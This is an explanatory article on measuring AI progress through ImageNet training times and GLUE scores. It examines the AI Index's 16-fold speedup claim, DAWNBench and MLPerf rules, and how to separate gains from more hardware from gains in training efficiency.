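# Measuring the pace of AI progress with training times and GLUE scores

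## Two ways to track AI progress with a benchmark

The AI Index is an annual Stanford University report that collects data on artificial intelligence (AI), including research papers, investment and the performance of AI systems on standard tests. The second edition, *The AI Index 2018 Annual Report* (Shoham, Perrault and colleagues, 2018), made two claims about the speed of technical progress. The first was that the time developers needed to train a program to classify photographs from a collection called ImageNet fell from about an hour to about four minutes between June 2017 and November 2018, making training 16 times faster. The second was about GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a set of nine language-understanding tasks that researchers released in May 2018. Within months, the best system had closed roughly half the gap between the first published result and the estimated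 score of non-expert people, about 90 out of 100.

The Index started in 2017 and grew out of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) now hosts it. A steering committee directs the work, and in 2018 its members came from Stanford, Harvard, MIT, OpenAI, McKinsey and SRI International. They described their mission as "to ground the conversation about AI in data", and they wrote for policymakers, executives and journalists as well as researchers. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) is the ninth edition.

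Much of the Index's data measures activity, such as papers, patents, start-up funding and conference attendance. On its web page for *The 2018 AI Index Report* (2018), Stanford HAI calls these "how much" measures and separates them from "how good" measures, which track what AI systems can do. Training time and GLUE scores are both "how good" measures, and both depend on a benchmark.

### What a benchmark is

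A benchmark is a fixed task with fixed data and a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. ImageNet is the best-known example in image recognition. Fei-Fei Li and her collaborators created it in 2009 as a public collection of labeled photographs. By August 2014 it held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories (Russakovsky, Deng et al., *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). The categories come from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning.

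The benchmark is much smaller than the full ImageNet collection. For a yearly competition that began in 2010, the organisers chose 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images, and kept this selection separate while the rest of ImageNet grew. The selection changed over the first few years. In 2011, for instance, the organisers replaced 321 categories because some, such as "New Zealand beach", were hard to locate within a picture. Researchers later adopted the 2012 version as their standard. Its task is to supply the one correct label for each photograph.

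The programs that classify images best are neural networks. A neural network uses millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to convert an image into a score for each category. Training is the search for good values of the weights. The computer takes a small batch of labelled images, calculates how far the network's answers are from the labels, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats with the next batch. *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* (Goyal, Dollár and colleagues, 2017), whose one-hour run is the first in the AI Index's series, started from a recipe with batches of 256 images. At that size, one pass through the training set takes about 5,000 steps, and a full run makes dozens of passes. This is why training used to take days, and why its length is worth measuring.

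A network with millions of weights can memorise its training images, so its accuracy on those images proves little. Researchers therefore score it on held-out data, meaning images it was not trained on. *Eval Factsheets* (2025) lists the sizes of ImageNet's two held-out sets. The validation set contains 50,000 images with public labels, which researchers can use to check their own work. The test set contains 100,000 images whose labels the organisers kept private. Contestants had to send their predicted labels to a server and learned the results at the end of the competition period. After the competition ended in 2017, there was no private test to follow, and Shoham and colleagues tracked accuracy through the validation scores that researchers reported in their papers.

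There are two common ways to count a correct answer. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the network's first guess is the correct label, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct label is among its first five guesses. *Ristretto* (2016), a paper on fitting image networks to computer hardware, explains that most researchers preferred the more forgiving top-5 measure because some of the 1,000 categories are so similar that even people struggle to tell them apart. The competition winner's top-5 error rate on the test images fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012 and 2.25% in 2017, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

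### Fixed quality or fixed task

Every benchmark result involves both a system's performance and the resources used to achieve it. A curve over time usually tracks one of these, while the other may be held fixed or allowed to vary, depending on the benchmark's design.

The training-time curve holds quality fixed and tracks training time. For a chosen target accuracy *a*, it shows the shortest training time *T*(*t*) that anyone had reported by date *t* for a network that reaches *a* on held-out images. In the AI Index's series, this time falls from 60 minutes to 30, 15, 6.6 and finally 3.7. *Massively Distributed SGD* (Mikami, Suganuma and colleagues, 2018), which reports the last result, lists top-1 accuracies between 74.9% and 76.3% for all five runs. The last network in the series was thus no better at recognising photographs than the first, but it took less time to train.

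One advantage of this design is that it allows very different systems to be compared. DAWNBench, a Stanford project that timed training from start to finish, argued that a common accuracy target makes the comparison fair even when entries use different hardware, software and training procedures.

The GLUE curve instead tracks the score on a fixed set of nine tasks. For each date *t*, it shows *S*(*t*), the highest score that any system has reached by then. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) accepts any method that can produce answers for all nine tasks, and its website ranks systems by average score, regardless of how much a developer spent on training. The AI Index (2021) observed that most of its performance measures likewise show the best system at each date on an unchanging benchmark.

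Both curves track the best result to date, so they can move in only one direction. For the 2018 GLUE graph, Shoham and colleagues included a submission only if it beat every earlier one, and they left out results that competitors had chosen to keep private. The graph therefore shows the best public results, and a typical system of the same date could score well below them.

The two designs also lead to different units. Minutes have a true zero, so a fall from 60 minutes to 3.7 can be called a 16-fold gain. A GLUE score has a ceiling of 100, and a ratio between two such scores would mean little. Shoham and colleagues instead gave the rise as a share of the gap between the first published baseline and an estimate of human performance. "Sixteen times faster" and "half the gap" are therefore not on the same scale, and nobody can tell from the figures alone which of the two fields moved faster.

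### What the AI Index claimed for each measure

In the Index, Shoham and colleagues called training time a proxy for the time that "well-resourced actors in the AI field" need to train large networks. They argued that faster training on ImageNet should go together with faster training in other applications, because image classification is a fairly generic case of supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples with known answers. They also saw the fall in training time as a sign of the "industrialization of AI research" and attributed it to algorithmic innovations and investment in infrastructure.

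The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019) gave a commercial reason to care about training time even if the finished network is no better. Developers who can retrain a network quickly can keep a product up to date as new data arrive. Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and a member of the AI Index steering committee, had already given a scientific reason in his newsletter, Import AI (2018). He wrote that a bigger computer, like a bigger telescope, may let researchers see farther, because they can run a faster loop of experiments at greater scale. On this view, shorter training times affect capability indirectly, by letting researchers try more ideas in a month, some of which may result in better systems.

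GLUE reflects capability more directly, since a higher score means more correct answers. Shoham and colleagues wrote that it was meant to "encourage the development of systems not tailored to specific tasks". Its creators, Wang and colleagues, stated the same aim. They complained that most language systems served a single task and struggled with text from unfamiliar domains, whereas human understanding of language is general and flexible. They therefore averaged scores over a diverse set of tasks, some with very little training data, expecting that a system would have to carry knowledge from one task to another to do well.

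The 2018 report's overview describes technological performance as "improving across the board". But the report also lists tasks on which AI had reached human level, including ImageNet, and warns that such achievements "say nothing about the ability of the systems to generalize to other tasks".

### From a fast curve to fast-growing capability

Outside the report, writers readily use a single curve to describe progress in AI as a whole. Clark (2019), in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, used ImageNet to give a committee of the US House of Representatives a sense of the "underlying pace of progress". He explained that in 2010 a computer could list five labels for a picture and have the right one among them about 72% of the time, and that by 2017 it managed this more than 97% of the time. He immediately added that this was progress on one dataset and correlated only loosely with better performance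 on other specific tasks. The trade publication Datamation, in *The Artificial Intelligence Index*, put the Index's later training times, which fell from about three hours to 88 seconds, under a heading about the "stunning" recent advances in AI.

People who use a benchmark this way observe that the curve moves fast and conclude that AI capability is growing fast. This inference depends on five premises.

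1. The curve measures the same thing at every date. For training time, this covers the images, the target accuracy and the moments at which the clock starts and stops. For GLUE, it covers the nine tasks, the test examples and the rule for averaging the results.

2. The gain comes from better methods, and not only from more resources. A training run becomes shorter when somebody finds a procedure that needs fewer calculations. It also becomes shorter when a laboratory spreads the same calculations over more processors. A GLUE score can likewise rise because a developer has found a better way to learn from text, or because the developer has trained a larger network on more of it.

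3. The score reflects the ability that gives the benchmark its name. Specialists in testing speak of construct validity. GLUE has "language understanding" in its name, so the premise requires that systems gain points because they understand English better, and not through some other route to the right answers. With training time, the ability in question belongs to the developers. It is their capacity to produce a trained network quickly when they need one.

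4. Equal steps on the scale are equal amounts of progress. On GLUE, a rise from 60 to 70 would then count for as much as a rise from 80 to 90. For training time there is first a choice of scale to make. In minutes, the first step of the 2018 series (from 60 to 30) saved thirty and the last (from 6.6 to 3.7) saved about three, a tenth as much. As ratios, the same two steps are gains of 2 and 1.8, and look nearly alike.

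5. The task stands for AI capability at large. The measurements concern photographs in 1,000 categories and nine exercises on English sentences, while the conclusion concerns AI. The AI Index went part of the way in 2019, when it presented ImageNet accuracy as a proxy for broader progress in supervised learning for image recognition. That is still one branch of the field. The premise has to reach further, to systems that hold a conversation, plan a sequence of actions or control a robot.

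## Training time to a target accuracy

Time to accuracy is the clock time that a system needs to train a model to a stated accuracy on held-out data. It is the product of two factors:

*time to accuracy = number of epochs needed × time per epoch*

An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. A faster machine shortens each epoch. The number of epochs needed depends on how much the network learns from each pass, and several changes that speed up a machine also make the network learn less per pass.

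Coleman, Kang and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark*, measured this trade-off in entries to MLPerf, an industry benchmark of training speed. Two entries trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, one on a single NVIDIA server with eight graphics processors (GPUs) and the other on 80 such servers. The larger system processed images 28.2 times as fast, but it used batches of about 16,000 images instead of 4,000, and with the larger batches the network needed 82 epochs instead of 63. It therefore reached the target accuracy only 21.6 times as fast. The loss was much greater for a translation model, where a 10.9-fold gain in processing speed made training only 3.6 times as fast because the number of epochs rose from two to six.

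Larger batches need more epochs because the network adjusts its weights only once per batch. On ImageNet, an epoch contains about 320 adjustments with batches of 4,000 images and only 80 with batches of 16,000. Each adjustment is more reliable with the larger batch because it uses more images, but it is not four times as useful. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) reports that increasing the batch size from 4,000 to 16,000 requires about 30% more computation.

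Lower numerical precision carries a similar risk. Computers can multiply and move shorter numbers faster, but the extra rounding may keep the network from ever reaching the target. Mattson and colleagues warn that the accuracy of a low-precision run may fall behind that of a full-precision run only after tens of epochs. Timing just a few epochs would miss that loss, so a fair test has to run training to the end.

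How high the target is set also matters. In Stanford DAWN's *An Analysis of DAWNBench v1, a Time-to-Accuracy Benchmark for Deep Learning*, the organisers of the DAWNBench competition tried training schedules designed to get a network to 91% or 92% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet quickly. They found that tuning for a lower target can prevent a network from reaching a higher one, so a low target would reward developers for producing worse networks faster.

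### DAWNBench's rules and records

The Stanford team launched DAWNBench in November 2017. The main competition ended in April 2018, but the organisers accepted further entries until 27 March 2020. To qualify on ImageNet, a network had to reach 93% top-5 accuracy on the validation set. Entrants chose their own network, training procedure, software and hardware, but had to describe their system and report its validation accuracy after every epoch. They did not have to publish their code, though everyone who entered an image classifier did. A separate ranking compared the price of a training run on rented cloud computers.

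Stanford DAWN reported that by the end of the main competition, the best ImageNet training time had fallen by orders of magnitude. The table shows leading entries from April 2018 onwards, taken from Stanford DAWN's list at the close of the competition and the final list in its *DAWNBench*. The V100 is an NVIDIA GPU, and a TPU is a processor Google designed for neural networks.

| Date | Time to 93% top-5 accuracy | Entrant | Hardware |
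|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | 2 h 57 min 28 s | fast.ai | 8 V100s in one Amazon cloud server |
| April 2018 | 30 min 43 s | Google | Half of a TPUv2 Pod |
| September 2018 | 18 min 6 s | fast.ai and DIUx | 128 V100s in 16 Amazon cloud servers |
| December 2018 | 9 min 22 s | Huawei Cloud | 128 V100s |
| May 2019 | 2 min 43 s | Huawei Cloud | 128 V100s with a fast InfiniBand network |
| March 2020 | 2 min 38 s | Alibaba Cloud | 16 Alibaba cloud servers |

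All six entries used a version of ResNet-50. The three-hour run was the fastest on GPUs in April 2018, although three entries on Google's TPUs were faster. Five months later fast.ai, a small research group, used 16 times as many V100s and finished about ten times as fast. Between September 2018 and May 2019, the record time fell by a factor of almost seven while the number of V100s used to set it stayed at 128. A graph of the times alone would show two steep falls, but not that the number of V100s rose only in the first.

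A list of records also depends on who takes part. In November 2018, Mikami and colleagues reported their 3.7-minute run, the last point in the AI Index's 2018 series. A month later, the DAWNBench record was still more than nine minutes. Both series measure training time on much the same task, but they have different entrants and accuracy targets, so their points should not be plotted on the same curve.

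### The techniques behind the records

The fastest entries divided the work among many processors, each holding a full copy of the network. At every step, each processor takes its own share of the batch and calculates a gradient, which lists how much, and in which direction, a small increase in each weight would change the error. The processors then average their gradients and all use that average to update their weights, so the copies remain identical.

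This arrangement works well only with large batches. If 128 processors shared a batch of 256 images, each would get two images, finish almost immediately and spend most of its time waiting for the exchange. Giving each processor 32 images requires a batch of 4,096. Every large-scale entry that Coleman and colleagues examined used large batches for this reason. Processors can instead apply their changes without waiting for one another. This saves time at each step, but some processors then calculate gradients from outdated weights, and the network learns less from the same data.

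#### Learning-rate warm-up

Large batches leave fewer steps per epoch, so each step has to move the weights further. The learning rate, written η, controls how far. If *w* stands for the weights and *g* for the gradient, the basic update is

*w* ← *w* − η*g*

A common rule, which Goyal and colleagues used for their one-hour run, is to raise the learning rate η in proportion to the batch size. Going from 256 to 8,192 images would make η 32 times as large. Early in training, the weights are still close to their random starting values and the gradient changes sharply from one step to the next, so a very long step can disrupt the network so badly that it does not recover. Developers therefore use learning-rate warm-up, in which they start with a small learning rate and raise it gradually to its full value over the first few epochs.

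With large batches, even small differences between software packages can affect the result. Most training programs add momentum, a running sum *m* of past gradients that smooths the path of the weights. Mattson and colleagues point out that there are two ways to calculate it. The program Caffe uses

*m* ← α*m* + η*g*, then *w* ← *w* − *m*

while PyTorch and TensorFlow use

*m* ← α*m* + *g*, then *w* ← *w* − η*m*

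Here α sets how quickly old gradients fade. The two versions update the weights identically while η is constant, but they differ during warm-up, when η rises. In the first version, gradients already in the sum keep the lower rate they entered with, whereas the second applies the new rate to the whole sum at once. The difference is often tiny, but it can hinder training with large batches.

#### 16-bit arithmetic

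Neural network programs traditionally stored each number in 32 bits. The V100 has circuits, called Tensor Cores, for calculations with 16-bit numbers. In theory they can perform 125 trillion operations per second, compared with 15.7 trillion for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

A 16-bit number cannot represent very small values. Many entries in a gradient are tiny, and when the computer rounds them to zero, the corresponding weights stop changing. Loss scaling solves this problem. Before calculating the gradient, the program multiplies the loss, which measures the network's error, by a large constant such as 1,000. This makes every entry in the gradient 1,000 times as large and keeps it from being rounded to zero. The program then divides the gradient by 1,000 before adjusting the weights, so the size of the adjustment stays the same.

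Coleman and colleagues report that simply switching to 16 bits kept networks from reaching the target accuracy, that loss scaling fixed this, and that 8-bit training still generally failed in 2018. MLCommons (2026), the consortium that now runs MLPerf, reports that entrants were using several 4-bit formats by its June 2026 round.

#### Small images first

Some DAWNBench entrants, including fast.ai, also increased the size of the images during training, a method called progressive resizing. A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 can process images of different sizes because it applies the same small filters across the whole image. The number of calculations grows roughly with the number of pixels, so an image of 128 by 128 pixels needs about a third as many as one of 224 by 224. Entrants started with small images, from which the network could learn broad shapes with less computation, and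 moved to larger ones later so it could learn the detail needed to reach 93% accuracy.

Stanford DAWN removed optimisations from the fastest entry on CIFAR10, a dataset of much smaller images, and found that its speed depended on a combination of 16-bit hardware, software that supported it, and large batches with warm-up.

### How reliable the times are

Training starts from random weights and processes the images in random order, so two runs of the same program can need different numbers of epochs to reach the target accuracy. An entrant could in principle repeat a run many times and submit the fastest.

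Coleman and colleagues measured how much training times vary between runs by running the top DAWNBench entries again, in most cases five times each. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the times divided by their mean, was at most 12.2% for the ImageNet entries and at most 4.5% for those without unusual training methods. It was below 14% for the MLPerf entries they reported, but they left out translation entries that trained a Transformer network on many processors, which varied more. Almost all of the variation came from the number of epochs. One large Transformer entry needed 7.2 epochs on average, with a standard deviation of 2.1, while its time per epoch hardly changed.

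Random variation of this size cannot explain a fall from three hours to under three minutes, but it can determine which entry holds the record. The last two times in the table, 2:43 and 2:38, differ by only 3%, and several of the repeated entries varied at least that much by chance alone.

Some runs never reached the target accuracy. The fast.ai entry on one server reached it in 80% of its runs, and a version on four servers in only 60%. Coleman and colleagues suspect that progressive resizing made training less reliable. The evidence is limited, since 60% is three runs out of five, and versions on eight and 16 servers succeeded every time. Even so, a developer who has to start again after a failed run will spend longer than the recorded time.

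#### Accuracy on new images

Another worry was that entrants had fitted their methods to the validation set. A team that tries hundreds of settings and keeps the one that reaches 93% accuracy fastest may end up with settings that suit those particular images.

Coleman and colleagues collected 2,864 photographs from Flickr. They searched with the keywords for each ImageNet category, took the five most relevant results, and had a person mark each as correct or incorrect. They used only photographs posted after 1 January 2014, to avoid overlap with ImageNet. The final set covered 886 of the 1,000 categories.

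An ordinary ResNet-50, not trained for speed, reached a top-5 accuracy of 92.2% on these photographs, while the speed-optimised DAWNBench networks scored between 91.3% and 92.6%. With 2,864 images, a score near 92% has a standard error of about half a percentage point, so most of these differences are too small to mean much. An MLPerf entry did as well as the ordinary network on the stricter top-1 measure, scoring 77.6% against 77.4%.

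The Flickr set is an imperfect substitute for ImageNet's private test images, because taking the most relevant search results probably favours clear, typical pictures. Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that the set is not fully representative. Stanford DAWN also tested whether a fast-trained network was still useful for other tasks by retraining only its last layer on new categories. The network did nearly as well as an ordinary one on cats and dogs and on butterflies, and 1.87% worse on 200 kinds of birds, the hardest of the three tasks. The fast networks may be slightly worse, but there is no sign that they had merely learned to pass the validation set.

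#### Time spent on communication

The same study showed why adding processors gives diminishing returns. Processors must exchange gradients at every step, and this takes a larger share of the time when they are on different servers. For ResNet-50 on Amazon's cloud, Coleman and colleagues found that communication took about 18% of each epoch inside a single eight-GPU server and 53% across several servers. It took 65% in the MLPerf entry with 80 NVIDIA servers, even though the machines had a fast private network.

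Faster processors can make this worse, because when they finish their calculations sooner, the exchange takes up a larger share of the step unless the network speeds up as well. Goyal and colleagues had achieved better scaling in 2017 with an older and slower GPU. Coleman and colleagues attribute the difference to the processors and to Goyal's network, which was twice as fast as the one in Amazon's cloud. The faster type of network listed in Huawei's May 2019 entry also helps explain how the company cut its time so sharply with the same number of V100s.

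The processors ran below full capacity even when they were calculating. In fast.ai's ResNet-50 program, about 85% of the time went to operations that did not use the Tensor Cores. Many of these operations are simple, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and the processor spends most of its time on them fetching the numbers from memory. The record times of 2018 were therefore much longer than the hardware required, and better software could shorten them without new chips.

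### From DAWNBench to MLPerf

DAWNBench let entrants choose both their network and their hardware, which made it useful for testing new ideas but poor for comparing hardware. In April 2018 the fastest entry trained ResNet-50 on half of a TPU Pod, and the second-fastest trained a network called AmoebaNet on a quarter of one, so readers couldn't tell how much of the difference in time came from the network and how much from the number of chips. Technology companies and universities, including the DAWNBench team, created MLPerf in 2018 to make such comparisons fairer. Stanford DAWN stopped accepting new DAWNBench entries in 2020 in favour of MLPerf.

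MLPerf also measures time to accuracy, but Mattson and colleagues describe much stricter rules. In its closed division, everyone must train the same network in mathematically the same way as a reference program. This matters even for ResNet-50, which exists in at least five variants. Entrants may change the batch size and a few other settings, and during the review period they may copy a competitor's settings and submit again. Progressive resizing and new network designs belong in a separate open division. The first round, which ended in December 2018, set the ImageNet target at 74.9% top-1 accuracy, and the second raised it to 75.9%.

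To reduce the effect of luck, the original rules also required entrants to run each image test five times and every other test ten times. MLPerf drops the fastest and slowest runs and averages the rest. If a run needs fewer epochs than the reference program would with the same settings, the organisers adjust its time to the expected number of epochs, according to MLCommons' *MLPerf Training*. MLCommons puts the remaining uncertainty at roughly 2.5% either way for image tests and 5% for the others.

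The clock starts when the system first touches the training or validation data and stops when the network reaches the target. The measured time excludes starting up the computers and converting the images to a convenient format. Entrants may also leave out up to 20 minutes in which the software prepares the network for the hardware. Mattson and colleagues justify this by pointing out that commercial training runs are far longer, so the preparation would hardly matter there. But in a test that takes two minutes, the untimed preparation can last longer than the timed run. The results allow fair comparisons between systems, but they are a poor guide to the full wait for a trained network.

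The available hardware did not change in the six months between the first two MLPerf rounds. Yet Mattson and colleagues found that the best 16-chip systems became 1.3 times faster on average, despite higher targets on some tests. The fastest overall results in the second round also used several times as many chips as those in the first. MLPerf times, like DAWNBench times, thus reflect both better software and larger machines.

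Because of these differences in rules, the two sets of records can't be joined into a single curve. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* forbid comparing MLPerf results with non-MLPerf results, and allow comparisons between MLPerf rounds only if MLCommons has declared the versions compatible.

ImageNet classification, which the AI Index had chosen as a typical machine learning task, is no longer part of the training suite, the main competition for training speed. MLCommons' overview lists version 4.1 as the last to include ResNet-50 on ImageNet, but the technology news site Wccftech does not mention it among that version's tests, so it may have been dropped one round earlier. The next version, 5.0, appeared in June 2025 with a large language model, Llama 3.1 405B, as its new test (MLCommons, 2025).

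### What "trained" means in the 2026 results

MLCommons published the MLPerf Training v6.0 results on 16 June 2026, with entries from 24 organisations. The shortest time for Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's language model with 405 billion weights, was 7.07 minutes on 8,192 GPUs, according to a list that NVIDIA, the maker of the GPUs, compiled from the official results. Microsoft's cloud service Azure submitted that entry, as NVIDIA states in MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Results Discussion*.

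According to MLCommons' *About MLPerf Training*, each run, including Azure's seven-minute one, starts from a language model that Meta had already finished training. The working group first tried starting from a model at an early stage of training, after 32 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word). The number of steps needed to reach the target varied too much from run to run, so the group switched to the finished model, which behaved more predictably.

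Because the model was already trained, it had nothing left to learn from the benchmark's text, a large collection of English web pages. The group solved this by replacing the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens and gives each one a number. Meta's tokenizer has about 128,000 different tokens, and the replacement has 32,000. The model uses a table to look up what each token's number stands for. After the switch, most numbers refer to different pieces of text, so the table's entries no longer match. The run measures how quickly a computer system can train the model to use the new numbering.

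The run ends when the model reaches a log perplexity of 5.6 on held-out text. Log perplexity measures how badly the model predicts the next token. It is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, a value of 5.6 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 270 equally likely tokens. The older GPT-3 test, which the Llama 3.1 405B test replaced, had a target of 2.69, equivalent to about 15 tokens. The two tests use different tokenizers, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is wide enough to show that the new target is a convenient stopping point rather than the quality expected of a finished language model. The ImageNet test, by contrast, required ResNet-50 to start from random weights and come close to the best accuracy known for that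 network.

Some training runs take months because the model has to process trillions of tokens, and MLPerf entrants time only a small fraction of that work. A system that is twice as fast in the test may well be about twice as fast in a real training run, but the run would still take weeks or months. The benchmark therefore does not support NVIDIA's claim that its results ensure that companies can "compress standard multi-month training cycles into a matter of minutes or hours".

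Other language tests in the suite start from random weights. MLCommons designed one around Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, so entrants could run it on a single server without downloading a partly trained model. Its target is a log perplexity of 3.3. The chip maker AMD describes the test as an early part of training, in which the model improves quickly at first and then more slowly. GPT-OSS 20B, which joined the suite in 2026, also starts from random weights, and MLCommons says it covers only a "representative sliver" of a full training run. Its shortest time was 7.43 minutes on 512 GPUs. In both tests, a model counts as trained once it reaches a set point early in its development.

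The results also show that larger machines still lose time to communication. In MLCommons' collection of entrants' statements, the cloud company CoreWeave reports that it cut the training time for DeepSeek-V3, another large language model, from 5.54 minutes on 2,048 GPUs to 2.02 minutes on 8,192. Four times as many GPUs made the run only 2.7 times as fast, though CoreWeave calls this "near-linear".

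Training settings can matter even more. The computer maker HPE ran the Llama 3.1 405B test in the open division three times on the same rack of GPUs. The first run took 475 minutes. Reducing the number of warm-up steps to 150 cut the time to 158 minutes, and also using a smaller batch size cut it to 50 minutes, about a tenth of the original time. Part of this gain comes from the test being short, since a long warm-up takes up a much larger share of a short run than of one that lasts months.

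## Separating better methods from more hardware

Clock time alone does not show whether a training run became shorter through better methods or through more hardware. A rough way to separate the two is to multiply the time by the number of processors. One GPU working for one hour makes one GPU-hour, so half an hour on ten GPUs comes to five. A gain in speed then splits into two factors:

*gain in speed = growth in the number of GPUs × fall in GPU-hours*

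If a developer doubles the number of GPUs and the run takes half as long, the first factor is 2 and the second is 1. The developer has saved time without becoming more efficient.

### GPU-hours behind the DAWNBench records

The DAWNBench entries suit this calculation because every entrant had to reach the same accuracy and several used the same GPU, the V100. The table shows the results, using the times and hardware that Stanford DAWN lists.

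| Date | Entrant | V100s | Time | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | fast.ai | 8 | 2 h 57 min 28 s | 23.7 |
| September 2018 | fast.ai and DIUx | 128 | 18 min 6 s | 38.6 |
| September 2018 | the same three developers | 64 | 18 min 53 s | 20.1 |
| December 2018 | Huawei Cloud | 128 | 9 min 22 s | 20.0 |
| May 2019 | Huawei Cloud | 128 | 2 min 43 s | 5.8 |

Fast.ai's September record used 16 times as many GPUs as its April run but was only 9.8 times as fast, so it was less efficient, using about 39 GPU-hours instead of 24. The team's other September entry used half as many GPUs as the record and took only 47 seconds longer. It used 20 GPU-hours, 15% fewer than the April run, so the team had made its training more efficient over the summer. The record's extra GPU-hours more than cancelled that gain and shortened the time by only 4%, about as much as two runs of the same program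 can differ by chance. The two September entries used different versions of the software, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the extra 64 GPUs.

The May 2019 record, by contrast, was a real gain in efficiency. Huawei used 128 V100s, as fast.ai had, but needed 5.8 GPU-hours instead of 38.6. Some of the gain came from a faster network between the servers. Coleman and colleagues found that communication took up 53% of training time across several of Amazon's servers. If the same was true of Huawei's December run, a perfect network would have cut its time from 9:22 to about 4:24. Huawei reached 2:43, so it must have improved its software or its training procedure too.

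Another large gain came before the first row of the table. Stanford DAWN's April 2018 list includes a January run that cost $358.22 on the same type of Amazon server that fast.ai used in April for a $72.40 run. At fast.ai's rate of about $24.50 an hour, the January run must have lasted 14.6 hours and used 117 GPU-hours. Training time fell by a factor of about 320 between that run and Huawei's in May 2019. Using more GPUs accounts for a factor of 16 and greater efficiency for a factor of 20.

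### What a faster run costs

Time and cost can also move in opposite directions. In March 2020, Alibaba Cloud set the DAWNBench speed record with a $14.42 run that took 2 minutes 38 seconds on sixteen machines. It set the cost record the same month with a $7.43 run on one machine of the same type. The first run cost about $20.50 per machine per hour, and at that rate the second took about 22 minutes. The sixteen machines therefore finished about eight times as fast for almost twice the money. The choice between the two runs depends on whether a developer would rather save time or money, not on which method is better.

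Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, note that the lowest DAWNBench price for training an ImageNet classifier fell from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. They date the cheaper run to September 2017, but Stanford DAWN lists it under September 2018. They explain that several things affect the price, including better methods, faster chips, cheaper cloud computing and fuller use of the hardware. When they counted only the calculations needed for about the same accuracy, they found a tenfold fall over four years. Most of the fall in price must therefore have come from something other than methods that need fewer calculations.

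### The AI Index's 16-fold gain

The same test works on the AI Index's claim that ImageNet training became 16 times faster between June 2017 and November 2018, but it needs more care because the chips changed. The series begins with the one-hour run by Goyal and colleagues at Facebook, followed by a run on Google's TPUs. The third time comes from *Extremely Large Minibatch SGD* (Akiba and Suzuki, 2017) and the fourth from *Highly Scalable Deep Learning Training System with Mixed-Precision* (Jia, Song and colleagues, 2018). The series ends with a 224-second run by Mikami and colleagues at Sony. The final row of the table adds a later run on the same cluster, from *Yet Another Accelerated SGD* (Yamazaki, Kasagi and colleagues, 2019).

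| Date | Company | Processors | Time | GPU-hours | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Facebook | 256 P100s | 60 min | 256 | 76.3% |
| November 2017 | Google | a full TPU Pod | 30 min | n/a | 76.1% |
| November 2017 | Preferred Networks | 1,024 P100s | 15 min | 256 | 74.9% |
| July 2018 | Tencent | 2,048 P40s | 6.6 min | 225 | 75.8% |
| November 2018 | Sony | 2,176 V100s | 3.7 min | 135 | 75.0% |
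| March 2019 | Fujitsu | 2,048 V100s | 1.2 min | 42 | 75.1% |

Training time fell by a factor of 16.1 from Facebook's run to Sony's. Sony used 8.5 times as many GPUs, so GPU-hours fell by a factor of 1.9. By any reasonable way of dividing the gain, well over half of it came from using more GPUs.

More processors explain all of the reduction in training time up to November 2017. Preferred Networks used four times as many P100s as Facebook and finished in a quarter of the time, so both runs took 256 GPU-hours. In the Facebook paper, Goyal and colleagues had already started with a run of 29 hours on eight P100s, or 232 GPU-hours, and made it 29 times as fast with 32 times as many GPUs. If the AI Index had measured from that run to the same Sony run, it could have reported a gain of more than 460-fold instead of 16-fold.

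The remaining factor of 1.9 reflects a newer chip. Facebook's P100s worked with 32-bit numbers, while Sony's V100s mostly used 16-bit numbers. In a server with four V100s, Mikami and colleagues measured about 640 images per second for each GPU. Goyal's 29-hour run averaged about 140 per P100. The new chip and number format could therefore have cut GPU-hours by a factor of more than four. Sony achieved a factor of less than two because each V100 ran far more slowly when 2,176 of them had to work together than when only four did.

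Every GPU run in the AI Index's series trained the same network, ResNet-50, for 90 epochs, or about 115 million images, so none of the speedup came from methods that save calculations. The later networks were also slightly less accurate. Sony's accuracy was 1.2 percentage points below Facebook's, a gap much larger than the standard deviation of 0.09 points across five repetitions of Facebook's run. Developers can gain speed by accepting a loss of this size. Mikami and colleagues list two Google runs on 1,024 newer TPUs, one that reached 76.3% accuracy in 2.2 minutes and another that reached 75.2% in 1.8 minutes.

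Better methods still mattered, because without them the additional GPUs would have been of little use. When Goyal and colleagues raised the batch size from 256 to 8,192 images but left the learning rate unchanged, the network misclassified 41.7% of the validation images. With a higher learning rate and gradual warm-up, it misclassified 23.7%, almost the same as with small batches. This recipe failed at larger batch sizes, and Akiba and Suzuki needed a different form of warm-up to train with batches of about 32,000. These advances in training methods let developers use more hardware at once, but did not let them train with less.

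Fujitsu's run shows how much the choice of end point matters. Four months after the AI Index's last point, Yamazaki and colleagues matched Sony's accuracy on the same cluster with slightly fewer GPUs and a third of the GPU-hours. This efficiency gain was larger than the gain across the AI Index's whole series, and it came from using the same chips better.

### Training compute to a fixed accuracy

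GPU-hours still depend on the chip and on how busy the developer keeps it. To measure progress in methods alone, researchers count training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. For an image classifier,

*training compute = FLOP per image × images per epoch × number of epochs*

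If a new method reaches a given accuracy with half the training compute of an old one, its algorithmic efficiency is twice as high. This ratio is the same whether the chip is fast or slow.

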